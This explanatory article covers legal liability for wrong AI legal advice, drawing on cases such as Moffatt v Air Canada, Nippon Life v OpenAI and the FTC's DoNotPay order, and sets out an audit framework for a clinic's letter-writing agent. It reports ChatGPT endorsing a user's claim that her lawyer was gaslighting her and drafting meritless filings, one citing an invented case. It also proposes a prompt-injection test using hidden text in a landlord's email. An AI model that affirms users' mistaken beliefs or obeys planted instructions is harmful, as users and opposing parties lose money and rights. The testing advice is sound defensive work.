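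Lena bears the loss from the error first. Courts apply deadlines to people without lawyers too, and trusting a chatbot is unlikely to excuse her. If she sues ClaimHelp, the company can argue that she should have checked the date. A jury that put a quarter of the blame on her would reduce damages of $40,000 to $30,000.

A user who passes the advice on can also face legal action. If Lena had used ClaimHelp to handle a neighbour's claim, the neighbour could try to sue her, though courts rarely find that a friend who helps for free owes a professional's duty. She might also break the rules against practising law without a licence, which generally let people represent themselves but not others.

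### The business that runs the chatbot

Lena's most promising claim is against ClaimHelp, because it took her money and answered her question. The best-known decision on a business's liability for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*, Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had suggested that a passenger could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada did not allow that, and Moffatt claimed the $880 difference.

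According to Business Law Today, Air Canada replied that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. It also argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled on February 14, 2024, that the airline was responsible for everything on its site. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, says the reliance was reasonable and that Moffatt would not otherwise have flown at the last minute at full fare. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages.

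The ruling does not bind other courts, but its rejection of the "separate entity" argument is hard to fault. A chatbot has no money and cannot be sued, so accepting the argument would have left Moffatt with no defendant.

Lena's case is harder because ClaimHelp misstated the law, while Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's own refund policy, which the airline knew and controlled. Courts have traditionally treated a statement about the law as an opinion that the listener should not rely on, unless the speaker claims special expertise. Lena would therefore want to show the court ClaimHelp's advertisements.

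The other difficulty is the contract. Air Canada did not give the tribunal the terms it might have relied on, so *Moffatt* doesn't show whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline. ClaimHelp's terms might state that it gives information and not legal advice, which would help ClaimHelp argue that it owed no professional duty and that Lena's reliance was unreasonable. The terms might also cap its liability at a year's fees, which at $18 a month would limit Lena's recovery to $216 even if she proved everything else.

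Consumer law limits such terms in some jurisdictions. In the United Kingdom, a business cannot exclude its duty to perform a service for consumers with reasonable care and skill. A US court may also be reluctant to let a company advertise legal expertise and disclaim it in the small print, but Lena would have to litigate that question before a court considered the wrong deadline.

### The developer of the model

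Lena has no contract with the company that built the model. US negligence law generally protects strangers against injury and property damage but not against purely financial loss, partly because one careless statement could otherwise create liability to an unlimited number of people. Lena broke her wrist in the fall, but the wrong deadline caused her only financial loss. A court would probably reject her negligence claim because the developer owed her no duty of care, without considering the quality of the model.

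If her claim got further, she would have to show that a reasonable developer would have designed or tested the model differently, and one wrong answer does not prove that. She might argue that a system answering questions about deadlines should first ask who owns the building. The developer could reply that ClaimHelp wrote the instructions, chose the search database and decided to sell the result as legal help. ClaimHelp would blame the model. If Lena had asked ChatGPT directly, one company would have both developed the model and provided the service, but its terms would then apply to her.

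A different approach is to treat the AI as a defective product. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that this is the right way to understand *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a case about ChatGPT's legal help, because OpenAI promoted ChatGPT's ability to pass the bar exam but did not design it to meet the demand for legal help safely. The argument focuses on design choices that the developer controlled. But US product liability law has its own rule against recovering purely financial loss, so this approach would not solve Lena's main problem.

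### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A company cannot exclude this liability in its terms.

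These changes would remove several of Lena's obstacles, but they don't cover her kind of loss. The directive compensates people for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for professional purposes. Its preamble lists pure economic loss among the harms that do not trigger liability. The directive therefore doesn't cover money lost through a missed deadline, an unnecessary payment or a bad settlement. Companies cannot claim under it.

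Some legal errors could still qualify, for example if an agent permanently deleted a tenant's private photographs while organising evidence, or if wrong advice led to an eviction and diagnosed depression. Even then, a developer could point out that the directive does not treat information as a product. Courts will have to decide whether a wrong legal answer is faulty software or false information.

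Claimants in Europe still depend on national contract and negligence law to recover for ordinary financial harm. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Do licensing rules reach software?

Every US state restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers, with some exceptions. Definitions differ, but they usually separate general information from advice tailored to someone's situation. A web page that lists California's deadlines is information, while telling Lena which deadline applies to her fall looks much more like advice.

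Restrictions on who may practice law developed to protect clients and, later, to protect lawyers from competition. Both purposes still shape the argument over software. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, explains that many US states once let almost anyone represent others in court. New Hampshire gave that right to every citizen over 21 in 1842. Where restrictions existed, courts justified them as protection for clients. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court wrote of "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Later in the century, corporations began to compete with lawyers for work outside court. Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services in 1917, which protected lawyers' income as well as clients.

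Courts applied rules against unlicensed legal practice to software long before ChatGPT. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for preparing wills and contracts, amounted to unlicensed practice. The state legislature changed the law that year to exempt software with a clear statement that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a bankruptcy website whose software selected which legal exemptions its customers should claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in favor of a contract generator called Smartlaw in 2021 because the program assembled standard clauses from a user's answers and did not examine an individual case. A chatbot that reads a client's letters and recommends a step is harder to defend on that ground.

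England restricts fewer legal tasks. Anyone may give most kinds of legal advice, but only authorised people may conduct litigation or perform a few other reserved tasks. ClaimHelp could tell an English customer about a deadline without a licence but could not run the customer's court case.

Even where licensing rules apply, they do little for someone in Lena's position, because they mainly let the authorities stop a service or punish its owner. If she sued for damages, she would still have to show that the wrong answer made her lose the claim, since a missing licence does not by itself cause a loss.

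*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reported in 2026 that New York lawmakers were advancing a bill to bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to let affected users sue. If posing means only falsely claiming to be a lawyer, the ban would not cover a chatbot that displays a disclaimer and then drafts the whole lawsuit.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

The leading US test of these rules is a lawsuit by an insurer that had to respond to a ChatGPT user's filings. In its complaint of March 4, 2026, Nippon Life (2026) says that Graciela Dela Torre sued it over disability benefits and settled in January 2024. A year later, she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer explained that she had given up her claims and that the case was over. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and according to the complaint, ChatGPT concluded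 that he was.

Dela Torre dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion that ChatGPT had drafted. She filed it two days before the one-year limit for the grounds it raised, but the judge denied it because second thoughts were not a valid reason to reopen the case. Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* counts 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena in her attempt to revive that lawsuit. In a second lawsuit, she filed 44 motions and similar requests, according to Nippon Life, and one of her filings cited an invented case, *Carr v. Gateway*.

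Nippon Life makes three claims against OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago.

| Claim | What Nippon Life must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally and unjustifiably induced Dela Torre to break it | She wanted to reopen the case before she asked ChatGPT |
| Abuse of process | Dela Torre misused the courts for an ulterior purpose, and OpenAI aided her | OpenAI may not have known her purpose |
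| Unlicensed practice of law | OpenAI practised law in Illinois without a licence | The statute dates from the 1800s and refers to a "person" |

Nippon Life is seeking $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. The punitive sum is 33 times the claimed loss. The US Supreme Court has indicated that few punitive awards above nine times the loss will be constitutional, so Nippon Life is unlikely to keep the full $10 million even if it wins.

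OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case. It argued that "ChatGPT is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It added that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, and that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) summarises OpenAI's position as being that users are responsible for misuse.

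Nippon Life answers that it is suing OpenAI, which built the tool and is responsible for it. This answers the "not a person" argument fairly well, since a company can be a defendant whether or not its software is a person. But Nippon Life's first claim also requires intent. Kalish reports that the insurer cites research finding that AI agents persist, adapt and strategise in ways the law associates with intent. The insurer also quotes OpenAI's description of agents that hacked another company as "hyperfocused" on a goal. OpenAI replies that persistence is not enough and that the question is whether the AI "desired" the outcome.

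A user given a wrong deadline could avoid that debate by suing for negligence, which does not require intent. Nippon Life's position is nearly the opposite of Lena's. It never accepted OpenAI's terms, so the disclaimer does not bind it, but it also had no relationship with OpenAI that would create an ordinary duty of care, so it must rely on claims that are harder to prove. National Law Review suggests that the abuse-of-process claim requires only that OpenAI's system foreseeably produced meritless filings. The complaint's own summary of the law is mostly stricter and refers to people who "knowingly participated, aided, or abetted".

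The two sides also disagree about a change to OpenAI's terms on October 29, 2025, which, according to the complaint, prohibited tailored legal advice for the first time. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* explains that Nippon Life treats the change as evidence that OpenAI knew about the legal use and acted too late. This evidence may be weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's policies for companies that build on its models had included a similar restriction since 2023, and US evidence rules generally prevent a claimant from using a later precaution to prove earlier fault.

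The case was still pending on October 9, 2026. Kalish points out that Nippon Life did not invoke the 1917 ban on corporations practicing law, which seems to fit OpenAI better than the older statute. If the licensing claim fails, the decision may therefore leave largely open whether Illinois could stop a company from offering legal advice through a chatbot.

### The FTC and DoNotPay

A regulator can also act against a company for what it promises, without deciding whether its software practises law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, did this with DoNotPay, a subscription service that called itself "the world's first robot lawyer".

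The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that DoNotPay claimed to use legal expertise to avoid problems such as missed deadlines when filing small claims cases, but had not employed or hired any lawyers to test the quality of its legal features. An assault victim who chose "Sue Now" could enter only a short phrase about the incident, and the service then produced a half-page demand letter. DoNotPay's website also featured praise attributed to the *Los Angeles Times* that came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site for young writers.

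The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not claim to work like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence, such as objective tests by qualified people using methods the profession accepts. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

The order still allows DoNotPay to sell legal help if it describes the service honestly. This condition protects future customers from exaggerated promises, but the order does not compensate earlier customers for the value of legal claims they may have lost. The order also has limited reach over a general chatbot whose owner makes no promises about legal work.

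California's bar had separately accused DoNotPay of practising law without a licence. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) supported the FTC's case but declined to endorse that accusation. He doubted that enforcing lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a company offered accurate legal advice, or honestly advertised a lesser service.

### Licensing the firm behind the AI

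England regulates AI legal services under its existing system for law firms. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced that it had approved its first purely AI-based firm, Garfield.Law. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts, initially of up to £10,000, through the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Its founders are Philip Young, an experienced litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist.

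The SRA checked how the firm would review its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system cannot propose case law, because the regulator considers invented cases a high risk. It needs the client's approval before each step. The firm supervised claims more closely during the launch phase. Named solicitors answer for all of the system's output and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance.

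The last two conditions would help someone like Lena most. Client approval stops the software from filing anything the client doesn't want, but a client who doesn't know the law can easily approve a wrong date. With a named solicitor and an insurer, the client at least knows whom to pursue and that there is money to pay a claim.

The restrictions also make Garfield least helpful in the disputes that most need legal judgment. The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* reports that it gives no advice on the merits of a case. A business with an undisputed invoice may not need that advice, but one whose customer disputes the quality of the goods probably does.

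Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reported a court win for the firm in June. Lawfairy, a "technology-only" firm, has since completed its first consumer case, in which a Swiss client obtained a UK visa (Rose, *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*, 2026). Conclusive Legal, which describes itself as AI-powered but "human first", began offering fixed-price litigation on November 24 (Legal Futures, *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval*, 2026). Individual wins show that these services can work, but they do not establish how often the services fail.

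The US states of Utah and Arizona have loosened their rules on legal services. In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which approved companies may offer legal services that the usual rules would forbid, including through software. The companies report data on their services and complaints. Since 2021, Arizona has let people who are not lawyers own law firms, provided the firm has a lawyer responsible for compliance. This makes it easier for a technology company to own a law firm, but does not license the company's software to practise on its own.

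Complaint data from such schemes are likely to understate harm from wrong legal advice. Lena had no reason to complain for 14 months, until the city rejected her claim. If she had been wrongly told that she had no claim and believed it, she might never have discovered the mistake. Regulators could learn more by having lawyers review a random sample of finished cases.

### Protection and access

The case for allowing imperfect AI advice is that most people who use it would not otherwise have a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour would use up a $2,400 deposit in eight hours. Many people have already turned to AI. Kalish cites two studies in which detection software flagged AI writing in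 more than 18% of court filings by people representing themselves, although such software makes mistakes.

Suppose 100 people have valid claims too small to interest a lawyer. Thirty would file on time without help and 60 with a chatbot, but two of the original 30 would miss the deadline because the chatbot gave them the wrong date. Banning the chatbot would protect those two, but 32 others would lose their claims. Allowing it without liability would help those 32 but leave the two to bear the whole loss from its errors.

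The benefit depends on what the user would have done otherwise. Dela Torre already had a lawyer, whose advice was correct, and by Nippon Life's account ChatGPT led her to reject it. Other people can also bear some of the burden. The insurer puts its own costs at about $300,000, and judges have to read every filing. Anyone who defends AI advice because it widens access to legal help has to count these burdens too, but not an opponent's irritation at facing a better-equipped claimant.

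Compulsory insurance would be better than a ban or a disclaimer. If a service's errors made one customer in 1,000 lose a claim worth $40,000, full compensation would add $40 to the price for each customer, before the insurer's expenses. At one in 10,000, it would add $4. A service that made more errors would therefore have to improve or charge more. Insurers would need credible error rates to set premiums. Customers would also need a simple way to claim compensation, because those who cannot afford a lawyer for the original dispute cannot afford one to sue the service's owner.

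## Deciding whether a system is fit for a legal task

An insurer that covers wrong legal advice needs to know how often a particular service makes costly mistakes, and so does a law firm or legal aid clinic before it lets an agent send work that no lawyer has read. Benchmark scores don't show this, because they come from different tasks and documents, and usually a different harness. Researchers, regulators and advisers to the courts have proposed frameworks for deciding whether a system is fit for use, but most of these frameworks list what to examine and don't specify what result would be good enough.

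### What the frameworks measure and leave out

Hu and colleagues divide evaluation into outcome, reasoning and trustworthiness, and discuss an existing benchmark for each. Their example for outcomes is LexEval, a Chinese set of 14,150 questions. LexEval grades written answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. This is a poor test of a legal letter because a serious error may change only one word. If the correct sentence is "The landlord must return the deposit within 21 days", the same sentence with "60" in place of "21" would score 0.89 out of 1, since eight of its nine words match. Hu and colleagues also point out that LexEval's privacy questions test whether a model knows privacy law, not whether it keeps a client's secrets.

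JudiFair, an example of a test for trustworthiness, uses paired cases to look for bias. It contains 177,100 cases based on 1,100 Chinese judicial documents. It also compares the sentences the model gives with those of human judges, to see whether the model's errors are larger for some groups than for others. These tests all assess the model's output, and they don't help a clinic decide how many letters a lawyer should read.

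In "verified generation", the checks are part of the system. *Trustworthy Legal Reasoning* (2026), a survey of this approach, gives each legal rule *r* a period *T*(*r*) and a set of places *J*(*r*) in which it applies. A system may use the rule for an event on date *t* in place *j* only if:

*t* ∈ *T*(*r*) and *j* ∈ *J*(*r*)

For example, California's requirement that landlords photograph a flat after the tenant leaves would pass this check for a tenant who left in March 2026, but not for one who left in March 2025, before the requirement began.

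The survey also proposes that a system abstain when its confidence is below a threshold set with the help of legal experts. Its mathematics for this is flawed because it requires the system's set of possible answers to contain the right one at least, say, 95% of the time, but represents abstention as an empty set, which never contains the right answer. The system could therefore abstain on no more than 5% of questions. A clinic instead needs to know what share of the letters the agent sends contain serious errors. The survey acknowledges that large-scale evidence from the field is limited and that it covers liability only briefly.

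Guidance for courts concentrates on procedure. The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), recommend introducing generative AI in three phases. The first covers administrative work, such as extracting names and dates from documents. The second covers routine drafting, and the third covers case-law analysis and proposed drafts for standardised cases. Courts may enter the third phase only after a positive evaluation of the earlier ones, and they need a plan for going back. CEPEJ proposes running the pilots on small money claims and similar cases in which all the evidence is in documents. Cases that involve minors, fundamental rights or detention stay with a human judge. The description of the phases doesn't specify what error rate would count as a positive evaluation.

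UNESCO's guidelines for courts set out 15 principles, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* lists transparency, auditability and information security among the matters they cover. A court that follows the guidelines will make its system auditable, but it still has to work out how many outputs to audit.

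Some of this guidance is in use. Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support* reports that Paraguay's Supreme Court has adopted rules that limit AI to a supporting role and require courts to disclose its influence. Colombia's judicial council also wrote guidelines with UNESCO, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*. Adoption shows that courts can turn the principles into rules, but not that the rules reduce errors. Many courts started using AI before they had such guidance. In an October 2025 CEPEJ survey, two months before CEPEJ adopted its guidelines, 46% of 33 respondents said their courts used generative AI, mostly off-the-shelf products.

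England has gone furthest in testing a system on real clients, through the debt-recovery firm Garfield.Law. Legal Futures reported that its founder, Philip Young, read every document at launch and planned to move later to what he called a "risk-based sampling approach". The firm also agreed to meet its regulator quarterly, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*. By mid-2026, clients had started more than 600 claims (Slaughter and May, *First court case win for AI powered law firm*). A formal letter demanding payment cost £7.50 at launch, which buys three minutes of a solicitor's time at £150 an hour, so the firm can hardly go on reading every letter. Yet English regulators have not said what should replace full reading. Legal Futures' *Competence in an AI world* (2026) notes that neither the solicitors' nor the barristers' regulator offers a practical way to assess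 whether a lawyer's oversight of AI work is effective.

### Defining the task and the serious errors

Suppose a legal aid clinic in California sends 2,000 letters a year demanding the return of tenants' deposits. May an AI agent send them without a lawyer reading each one?

The clinic first has to say exactly what the agent may do. It may send one letter, demanding only the deposit, for a tenant who has moved out, if the landlord has sent neither the deposit nor an itemised statement within 21 days. It may not answer the landlord's reply, accept an offer or file a claim. These limits matter because the clinic can correct most mistakes in a first letter by sending a second one. The federal rule on signed filings doesn't apply because a demand letter isn't a court filing, but the clinic's lawyers must still supervise the work competently.

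An error is serious if it could cost the tenant, or anyone else, money or legal rights. Examples are a letter to the wrong landlord, a wrong sum, an admission that the tenant stained the carpet, or a threat to call the police unless the landlord pays, which could amount to extortion. Sending a letter in a case that the agent should have passed to a lawyer is also a serious error, but a clumsy sentence is not. The clinic has to write this list before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to reclassify the errors it finds.

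### Testing on local cases

The clinic can build the first test from its own closed files, with two lawyers agreeing on the correct results in advance. Some cases should come in pairs that differ in one fact, such as whether a statement was sent on day 21 or day 22. Others should contain traps found in real files: a notice and an email with different leaving dates, an old letter that quotes a repealed cap on damages, a tenant in the armed forces. CEPEJ warns courts about instructions to AI hidden in documents as invisible text. A landlord's email could contain one too, so the test should include an email with hidden text telling the agent to halve the demand.

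This test can rule an agent out, but it can't establish how often the agent will fail in practice, because the clinic chose the cases for their difficulty. The clinic needs to test the agent on ordinary cases picked at random to find that out.

### The 3/n rule

During a trial period, a lawyer reads every letter before it goes out, and a second lawyer audits a random sample as the agent wrote it, before any corrections. Suppose the audit covers *n* letters and finds no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and the errors are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

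(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 clean letters, the upper bound is about 1%, so the clinic's 2,000 letters a year could still contain up to 20 serious errors. Whether 20 is acceptable depends partly on how many the clinic's own staff make, which the clinic can estimate by auditing their letters in the same way.

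An agent needs a true serious-error rate well below 1% to pass reliably. At a rate of 0.5%, it would produce 300 clean letters only 22% of the time, and at 0.1%, 74% of the time. One serious error in 300 letters raises the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6%. The clinic may then want to check another 174 letters and accept the agent if they are all clean, since one error in 474 also gives an upper bound of 1%. But an agent with a true rate of 1% would pass this two-stage test 7.5% of the time, compared with 5% for the single sample of 300. The clinic should therefore fix the sample size beforehand.

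The rule also assumes that the auditors find every serious error in the sample. If they find only 80%, then finding none in 300 letters supports a serious error rate below 1.25%, and the clinic needs 375 such letters to support a rate below 1%. Auditors who read only the letter will miss omissions, so they have to open the file and work out the deadline and the sum themselves. At 20 minutes a letter and $150 an hour, auditing 300 letters costs $15,000.

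The overall error rate can be low even when the rate for a small group is high. If one tenant in 20 is in the armed forces, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them, and even if all 15 letters are free of errors, the error rate for that group could still be 18%. The clinic can audit the group separately or send all of the group's cases to a lawyer.

Sampling has to continue after the trial. Young told Law360's *AI-Powered Law Firm Sparks Debate On Legal Sector's Future* (2025) that software could do a first sift and people need to step in only when something looks doubtful. This directs lawyers' time to likely problems, but they will never see an error that the software doesn't flag. The clinic therefore also needs to check a random sample of the letters that passed. Even a small sample can reveal a fault that affects many letters. If a change in the system spoils 10% of letters, a random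 sample of 30 will include at least one spoiled letter 96% of the time.

### When reading every letter pays

Let *p* be the probability of a serious error in a letter, and *L* the average loss it causes. Without review, the expected loss per letter is *pL*. A review that costs *c* and catches a share *d* of the errors reduces that loss to (1 − *d*)*pL*. It is worth its cost when:

*d* · *p* · *L* > *c*

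Suppose a lawyer spends ten minutes reviewing each letter, at a cost of $25, and catches 60% of the serious errors. The table shows how much loss this review would prevent per letter.

| Loss from a serious error | Error rate 1% | Error rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| $600 (a quarter of the deposit) | $3.60 | $0.36 |
| $2,400 (the whole deposit) | $14.40 | $1.44 |
| $7,200 (the deposit and the maximum extra damages) | $43.20 | $4.32 |
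| $30,000 (for example, in an eviction) | $180.00 | $18.00 |

At an error rate of 1%, the review pays for itself only if an error would cost more than about $4,170. At 0.1%, it doesn't pay for itself even in the eviction case, but the clinic would need about 3,000 error-free letters to show that the rate is that low. People also tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, which weakens the case for review.

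A slower review is worth the money only if the additional errors it catches would cost more than the extra time. Suppose a 10-minute review costs $25 and catches 60% of errors, while a 30-minute review costs $75 and catches 90%. At an error rate of 1%, the longer review is worth the extra $50 only when an error would cost more than about $16,700.

The result depends heavily on whose losses count. Suppose the clinic let the agent mention extra damages, and a letter told a landlord that $4,800 was already owed when no court had awarded it. A landlord who believed the letter and paid would lose $4,800, but the tenant would gain it and have no reason to complain. If such errors occurred in 1% of letters, review would prevent $28.80 of loss to landlords per letter, more than its cost of $25. A clinic that counted only its clients' losses would see no benefit from review. A company that counted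 only its own liability, capped by its terms at $216, would gain at most $1.30 from each review.

Limiting each letter's demand to the deposit is a cheaper remedy than reading every letter, because the harness can block any draft that demands more. In general, anyone deciding how much review to require should include the losses of opponents, courts and other outsiders in *L*, because the people who agree on the service have no reason to count them.

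### When the agent must refer a case

Even if full review isn't worthwhile on average, it is worthwhile for some letters. The clinic can write down the conditions that identify them:

- The deposit is more than $4,000, which is close to the break-even point above.
- The documents disagree about when the tenant left, or about the sum paid.
- The landlord has hired a lawyer, sued the tenant or claimed unpaid rent.
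- The tenant is a minor, is in the armed forces or may lose a home.
- The time limit for suing expires within 60 days.
- The agent can't find the text of the statute in force on the relevant date, or two separate runs produce different sums or deadlines.

The harness should check as many of these conditions as possible with ordinary code, because an agent that has misread the file may not notice that it should refer the case. The tenant should be able to ask for a lawyer at any point. If the conditions send a quarter of the cases to a lawyer, reading those 500 drafts costs $12,500 a year, compared with $50,000 for all 2,000. Broader conditions would make the service safer but bring it closer to full review.

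The clinic also has to name a lawyer who answers for the letters, as Garfield does, and who can switch the agent off. For courts, CEPEJ recommends that the state remain liable for damage that generative AI causes. Naming someone isn't enough without money to repair the harm. At an error rate of 1% and a loss of $2,400 per error, tenants would lose $48,000 a year, slightly less than the $50,000 the clinic saves by not reading every letter. The clinic could afford to compensate the affected tenants, or to insure against their losses, if it finds out who they are.

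On these figures, the clinic could reasonably let the agent send letters about deposits of up to $4,000 when none of the conditions applies, once an audit of 300 letters from such cases has found no errors. The answer would be different for filing claims or accepting settlements, because a second letter can't undo a mistake there.

### Records that make an error traceable

Suppose a tenant's letter says that the landlord's deadline was March 21, when it was March 22. The agent might have used the wrong leaving date, misread the statute or miscounted the days. To find out which, the clinic needs several records:

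- the version of the model, the instructions it received and the version of the harness
- the client's documents as they stood at the time
- every source the agent opened, with the exact text and the date
- each step, including searches, calculations and checks, with its result
- who approved what, when, and what they changed
- the letter as sent.

In this case, the record of steps shows that the agent took the leaving date of February 28 from the tenant's notice and never opened the email about handing over the keys on March 1. The agent applied the law and did the arithmetic correctly. The clinic can now search for other files with two different leaving dates and correct those letters too. Without the record of steps, it could apologise to this tenant but would have no way to find the other affected tenants.

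An explanation that the model writes afterwards can't replace a record of what the agent did, because the two may not match. A reviewer's approval is also weak evidence by itself, since it doesn't show that they checked the work. The time they spent and the changes they made are more informative. English law firms may soon need such evidence. *SRA supervision and AI* (Legal Futures, 2026) predicts that AI will intensify scrutiny of whether firms can show that they control the systems that deliver their services.

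Detailed records conflict with confidentiality, because they contain everything the client told the clinic. CEPEJ recommends that contracts require AI suppliers to destroy data after a set period. For legal work, that period should be at least as long as the time a client has to sue over a mistake, since many clients discover the loss late.

### Why an update reopens the question

The 300 clean letters are evidence about one combination of model, instructions, tools and type of case. If the supplier replaces the model, the 3/*n* bound no longer applies, even if the new model scores higher on average. Newer models sometimes do worse, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on Legal Research Bench. The bound also no longer applies if the law changes, because an agent that applied the old statute perfectly may now get every letter wrong.

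At 40 letters a week, the clinic needs about eight weeks to collect 300 new letters. OpenAI updated Astra for Law two months after launching it, so a clinic that restarted its audit after every such update might never finish one. Four full audits a year would also cost $60,000, which is more than reading every letter would cost.

Rerunning old cases is faster. The clinic gives the new version the 300 files it has already audited, and software compares the dates, sums, addressees and referrals in the two sets of letters. If 45 letters differ, a lawyer can check those in 15 hours, for $2,250. The lawyer should also read some of the letters that match, because a new admission about the carpet could appear in a letter with the correct dates and sums. Old files gradually become less representative, so the clinic has to keep adding recent ones. Until the new version passes, a lawyer reads every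 letter again.

The clinic can do this only if it knows something has changed. Its contract should fix the version of the model and require notice before the supplier withdraws it. *Trustworthy Legal Reasoning* recommends that updates be reversible and leave an auditable log, but a clinic can't go back to a model the supplier has switched off. Search indexes also change, sometimes daily. The clinic can't audit its agent every day, but it can run 30 cases with known answers each night and stop the agent if a result changes.

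A clinic that sends 100 letters a year would need three years to audit 300. It could instead pool its results with those of other clinics that use the same version of the system and the same instructions for the same kind of case.
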